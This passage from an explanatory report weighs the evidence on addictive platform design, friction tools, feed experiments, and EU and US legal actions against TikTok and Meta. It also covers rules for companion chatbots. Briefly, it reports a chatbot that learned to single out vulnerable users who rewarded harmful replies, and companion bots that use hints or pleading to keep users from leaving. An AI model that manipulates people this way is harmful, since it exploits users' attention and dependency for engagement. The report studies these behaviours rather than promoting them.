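Critics on the same forums reply that advertising would be the obvious use for such a power, yet companies still predict purchases poorly. YouTube recommends videos about games the viewer has never played. Supporters answer that platforms may deliberately hold back because advertisements that seem to read minds alarm people. That is possible, but if good and bad advertisements fit the claim equally well, advertising is not evidence for it either.

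A single advertisement usually has little effect. When Allcott and colleagues recruited people for their study, about 3.3 million people saw one of their ads and 0.8 percent clicked on it, which is close to the average for Facebook. However, this is better evidence against the claim that platforms control people's decisions than against the claim that people use platforms more than they want to. Joining a study or buying a sofa takes some effort, while watching one more video takes almost none, so a platform whose ads rarely persuade people could still keep them watching later than they want.

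Another reply is that people differ too much, and behave too erratically, for anyone to control them reliably. What someone does on her phone is also a small part of what she experiences and thinks. The amount of unwanted use varied widely among Allcott and colleagues' participants, which fits this reply and is evidence against a flaw that software can exploit in nearly everybody. But this variation does little to protect susceptible people, because software can learn to identify them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to identify the simulated users who rewarded harmful replies, even when they were only 2 percent of the total.

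The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow argues that people adapt to persuasive techniques. His column *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention* (2018) compares persuaders and their targets to predators and prey, which shape each other over time. In a summary of the column, *With repetition, most of us will become inured*, he recalls headlines on the website Upworthy promising that a video would hurt to watch but might also explain why. Everyone he knew shared them for a while, then the headlines became annoying, and finally people used the style only as a joke. Most people similarly do not become addicted to slot machines or the farming game *FarmVille*. Doctorow accepts that some people stay susceptible to each technique and that persuaders keep inventing new ones.

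The field evidence supports Doctorow's view that people adapt to individual techniques. Suggestions to take a walk lost most of their effect within six weeks, and Duolingo had to rotate its reminders because each one wore off. But people do not seem to adapt as well to a whole product. Facebook was sixteen years old when Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment, and it was still the app that participants most wanted to use less. One likely reason is that Facebook had kept changing, as Doctorow would expect.

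Recent evidence strengthens the case that AI can influence people. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) reports on four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans. The experiments covered people's views on policy and how much they might give to charity. The systems persuaded people by talking to them, rather than by finding hidden flaws in records of their behaviour. Being more persuasive than experts also doesn't mean that the systems could convince any person of any claim.

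The strong claim, that platforms have found flaws in the mind that give them firm control over their users, fits poorly with how easily people in the bonus experiment changed their behaviour. An offer of $2.50 an hour cut use by 39 percent, and limits that people set for themselves kept working for twelve weeks. One supporter of the claim has conceded that weaknesses in the mind are far less reliable than flaws in software. An operator could still have secret methods that it seldom uses, but nobody can estimate how strong they are if they have left no trace. The known effects are worrying even without such methods, because a small push repeated many times a day can take up much of someone's evening.

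### Who is more affected

The best evidence on vulnerability concerns people who already say they have a problem. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the payments and the limits both improved people's answers about addiction and well-being. The improvement was two to three times as large among participants with above-average addiction scores as among the rest, and the same was true of those who most wanted to cut down. The researchers assigned the payments and limits at random, so this evidence is more convincing than a survey that finds heavy users are unhappy. But they identified vulnerable people by how those people described their own use, which is little help in predicting who will develop a problem.

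*Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development* (Garg, Siriudomsait and Chidiac, 2026) explains that brain regions involved in reward mature at around 10 to 15, while the networks that regulate them develop into the mid-twenties. A thirteen-year-old may therefore feel the pull of a feed as strongly as she ever will, with less ability to resist it. The paper uses this to argue for adjusting feeds to a child's age, but does not test whether that would work. It also acknowledges that the evidence linking social media to mental health problems is mostly correlational, with small average effects and large differences between individuals.

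Direct comparisons of age groups have not yet shown a dramatic difference. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues found that adolescents were only slightly more sensitive to likes than adults in their thirties. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects when they looked only at participants under 30, whose average age was 24, but their study included nobody under 18. They suspect that adolescents form habits more readily and are less aware of their self-control problems, in which case the 31 percent estimate would be too low for them. An experiment that lets people limit their own use might not reveal this, because teenagers who have not yet decided how much social media is good for them have little reason to set a limit.

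The evidence on unwanted use is weakest for people with gambling problems. Allcott and colleagues point out that social media resembles gambling apps, since both are available at all hours and companies refine both with A/B tests. Psychiatrists also recognise gambling disorder as an addiction. But people who have trouble leaving a slot machine do not necessarily have trouble leaving a feed. Some gamblers keep playing to win back lost money, and feed users have no equivalent reason to continue. Researchers could test the connection by offering the same payments and limits to people with and without gambling problems and comparing each group's unwanted use.

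## Design changes and laws that weaken the hold

Users can reduce unwanted phone use by making it harder to open an app in response to a cue, or by cutting off the supply of new posts once the app is open. Only the company can change what its software is designed to achieve. Companies have little reason to make changes that reduce use, so courts and legislators have begun to press them to do so.

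### A pause before the app opens

Friction is a small delay or extra step between an urge and an action. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) reports a test of an app that adds friction. When a user taps an app she has selected beforehand, such as Instagram, one sec makes her wait a few seconds and then asks whether she still wants to open it.

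The researchers followed 280 people for six weeks. When the screen appeared, participants gave up 36 percent of their attempts to open the chosen app. By the sixth week, they also made 37 percent fewer attempts than in the first. A woman who tried to open Instagram 100 times in her first week would give up 36 times and get in 64 times. In the sixth week she would try only 63 times and, if she still gave up as often, get in about 40 times.

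The fall in attempts is the more interesting result, because the screen appears only after she has tapped the icon. The screen may have weakened the link between the cue and the tap, much as eating with their non-dominant hand made habitual popcorn eaters notice what they were eating. But she may also have learned that opening Instagram had become tiresome. People who install such an app have already decided to cut down, so others might delete it.

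In a second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers tested the parts of the screen separately. The option to back out had the strongest effect and the delay also helped, but a message inviting people to reflect did not help. People who open an app without thinking may need an easy way to leave it more than advice.

Advice may work better when it suits the person's situation. *MindShift* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that uses a language model to write messages based on what the person is doing and whether they seem bored, stressed or unable to stop. In a five-week trial with 25 people, users accepted its interventions 4.7 to 22.5 percent more often than they accepted those from simpler versions, and spent 7.4 to 9.8 percent less time on their phones. Varied messages should also lose their effect more slowly than a fixed one, as Duolingo found with its reminders, but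 five weeks is too short to be sure.

Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' study still had effective time limits after twelve weeks. This is the best evidence that people keep such tools, although the researchers had introduced participants to the feature.

### An end to the supply

Autoplay is the easiest part of the endless supply to remove, because many services already let users turn it off. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) studied 76 American Netflix users and had some of them turn off autoplay. This change significantly reduced how much they watched each day and how long they watched at a sitting.

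The people who turned autoplay off could have done so at any time before the study. Some may have liked autoplay, and others may not have known about the setting or never got round to changing it. The result is evidence that a feature can keep lengthening visits even when people can already turn it off.

Infinite scroll is harder to test because a researcher has to replace it with something. In *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) made some of their 30 participants react to each post before they could see the next. These participants remembered the posts significantly better than people with an ordinary endless feed, but most of them found the interface frustrating. Better memory suggests that they were paying more attention, but it doesn't show that they would have stopped scrolling sooner. A company would also be unlikely to adopt a feed that frustrates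 most of its users.

A more drastic method is to remove the feed and leave the rest of the site. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020) assigned each of 58 students to use Facebook without its newsfeed, with reminders of what they had come to do, or with only a different background colour. Removing the feed and showing reminders both helped students stay on task, but the reminders often annoyed them, and some students without a feed feared they were missing information.

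### A different goal for the software

Ranking posts by predicted engagement measurably increases the time people spend on a platform. In the large Facebook and Instagram experiment that found no change in hostility between political parties, some users got a feed with the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. Spending less time doesn't by itself make them better off, since a feed can also hold people by showing them posts they are glad to see.

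A company could instead rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues reranked Twitter feeds this way, the feeds were less angry, but they also showed readers less from the other political side. A company could also reward the software when people come back over the long term. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an impulsive visit makes another visit more likely for only a short time, while something of value brings people back for much longer.

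In an invented example, a prank video adds 0.5 visits a day at first, and the effect halves every day. A cooking lesson adds only 0.1 visits a day at first, but its effect takes 30 days to halve. The prank leads to about 0.7 extra visits in all and the lesson to about 4.3, so the software should prefer the lesson even if people watch the prank for longer. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues proved that, in their model, records of visits are enough to distinguish short-lived effects from longer-lasting ones, and they tested their method on simulated data.

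Habit is a serious problem for software designed to keep people returning over the long term, because the software would count habitual visits as evidence that people valued what they had seen. Long-term return is a better goal than one evening's viewing time when people return by choice. To find out whether they do, a company would still have to ask them or give them an easy way to stay away.

### The European findings

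The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the act through addictive design. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender as addictive features.

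The announcement adopts much of the psychological claim. It says that by "rewarding" users with new content, TikTok fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode". It also says TikTok disregards signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. It considers the existing time-management tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok's own test of a time-limit prompt gives this view some support. NPR reported in 2024, from documents in a Kentucky lawsuit, that the prompt had reduced teenagers' use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Users can dismiss both TikTok's prompt and the one sec screen with a tap, but one sec also lets them tap to back out of opening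 the app.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to Computer Weekly. It could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual revenue.

On 10 July the European Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta, and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names the same four features. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, real screen-time breaks and a less "engagement-oriented" recommender. The article also calls the legal basis contestable.

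The Digital Services Act does not mention addictive design, which leaves doubt about whether the act covers it. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, argues that the act's reference to well-being does cover it, but acknowledges that the term has no precise definition. Comparing the companies' risk assessments, she finds that Meta treats well-being as part of every other risk and does not analyze it separately in detail. TikTok has a separate category for it, and in 2024 described a default screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day for minors.

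In November the European Commission added a preliminary finding about TikTok's recommender, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a video about sadness or body image gets more and more videos like it. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), Isola explains that TikTok tries to break up runs of similar videos, but supports its risk rating partly with the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. That number doesn't measure runs of permitted videos. TikTok also reports how many people use its well-being tools, but doesn't show how the tools affect their use of the app.

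All these findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

### The American verdicts

An American law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In a five-week trial in Los Angeles, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman named in court as Kaley, or K.G.M., therefore blamed her addiction on the design of Instagram and YouTube instead of their content. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* lists endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications among the features they blamed.

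In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google was a substantial factor in harming her. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her ruling that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley, regardless of the content she saw there. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too. Meta expects the higher court to find that the case improperly evades Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech.

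A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. It found that the company's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and that Meta had misled users about the platforms' safety. Meta said it would appeal. A later New Mexico penalty of $25 billion concerned data privacy and hate speech rather than addictive design.

In August settlements with nearly every American state and territory, Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the settlements at up to $18 billion, while *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives $17.1 billion. In October, Meta also settled with two teenagers whose claims were about to go to trial in Los Angeles, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant.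 Thousands of other cases are pending.

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies had been careless and harmed one woman, Kaley. An experiment on autoplay instead measures how much the feature changes use on average. The verdict could be right about Kaley even if infinite scroll has little effect on most people. It also covers several features together, so designers can't use it to work out which one to remove.

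### An off switch for adults

In the autumn of 2026, the Commission also proposed two new laws: the KIDS Act, which covers minors, and the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law proposed on 11 November. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would apply to services whose design foreseeably encourages compulsive or excessive use. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, these services would have to let users switch off autoplay and endless content, notifications unrelated to their own activity, rewards for regular use such as streaks, and features that simulate personal relationships. The proposal does not say when use becomes excessive. Whether a service is covered may depend on the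 company's own records, because a company that refined a feature to produce an effect could hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable.

Critics think an off switch puts too much of the burden on users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares it to cookie banners, which companies made hard to get through. She reports that the Commission considered having the features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. They had chosen to respond, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants.

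The Netflix experiment supports the critics, since its participants had left autoplay on until researchers intervened. But the widespread use of time limits in Allcott and colleagues' study supports the Commission, because people do use controls they can easily find. How well Article 17 works may depend on whether companies put the switch on the scrolling screen or several menus away.

The Social Democrats in the European Parliament want addictive features to stay off unless a user explicitly agrees to them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the act would apply twelve months after entering into force, which leaves little time to redesign so many websites and apps.

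The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, is stricter. It would bar children under 15 from having independent accounts on social networks and video platforms with certain risky features, though parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, capped at one hour a day. Mondaq's *The EU's KIDS Act* lists infinite scrolling and notifications that bring users back among the features that trigger the age limits. This might give companies a reason to leave these features out.

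### Rules for artificial companions

A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots to remind people at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both laws also require procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

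An earlier draft of the Californian law went much further and would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. This wording closely matches the definition of Skinner's variable schedules. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. It would have been difficult to enforce, because almost any conversation is rewarding at unpredictable moments.

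Reminders every three hours will reach only the heaviest users, though these may be the people who most need a stopping point. In Fang and colleagues' trial, even people who used ChatGPT's expressive voice talked to it for only about six minutes a day.

Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act would require companies to avoid features that simulate personal relationships with minors in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, identifies this requirement as new, since existing EU law already prohibits some manipulative AI and usually requires chatbots to make clear that they are not human. Article 14 would also stop social networks from automatically activating a built-in companion or encouraging minors to use it. Companies could face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

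In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company could test for a harm that may appear only over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's sadness at the thought of parting from the chatbot rose mostly in the fourth week, so a one-afternoon test would have missed it.

The Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off simulated relationships, which would seem to leave little of a companion app. It would also ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which might cover a chatbot that keeps pleading with a user who has said goodbye. The ban would probably not cover a chatbot that hints just once that it has something more to tell the user, although that reply kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

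### How well the wording fits the experiments

Regulators and plaintiffs usually name several features at once. The experiments that changed one feature at a time give them uneven support.

| Feature | Who names it | What happened when researchers changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | The Commission, in its findings and in the Digital Fairness Act, and Kaley's lawyers | Netflix users watched less each day and in shorter sessions |
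| Infinite scroll | The Commission in both, and Kaley's lawyers | People remembered posts better when they had to react to each one |
| Notifications | The Commission in both, and Kaley's lawyers | Turning them off for a week or two did not clearly reduce checking |
| Personalised ranking | The Commission in its findings, and Kaley's lawyers | Facebook and Instagram users spent less time on a feed with the newest posts first |
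| Simulated relationships | The Commission, in both proposed laws | A warmer chatbot left people more attached, but less keen on it than at first |

The result for autoplay may not apply to TikTok. Netflix autoplay starts another episode, which may last most of an hour, unless the viewer intervenes. TikTok users normally swipe to reach the next video, so they already make a small movement every few seconds. Without autoplay they would also have to tap to start each video, which might bother them a great deal or become automatic within a day.

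Notifications have the weakest support as a cause of frequent checking. Infinite scroll has the largest gap between how often people blame it and how well researchers have tested it. Ruiz and colleagues measured memory in a small group, and Lyngs and colleagues removed the whole feed, so neither experiment shows what would happen if TikTok stopped the feed after twenty minutes and asked users whether they wanted more.

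The Commission's sentence about rewards and autopilot also combines two mechanisms that researchers distinguish. There is fair evidence that new content holds people's attention and brings them back, and also evidence that people pick up their phones without thinking. But an action on autopilot depends little on its reward, as Anderson and Wood found with habitual posters. A duller feed should end midnight scrolling if it is a search for rewards, while an interruption should work better if it has become automatic. The Commission asks TikTok for both a different recommender and real breaks, which is sensible while nobody knows which explanation is right.

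TikTok and Meta could quickly test the effects of a feed that stops, a feed with different ranking, or both, by giving them to randomly chosen users. The Commission has already used TikTok's internal data in its investigation and could ask for the results of such tests. But the Digital Fairness Act might make companies more reluctant to run them, because a company that has measured how much longer a feature keeps people scrolling cannot claim it did not foresee the effect.
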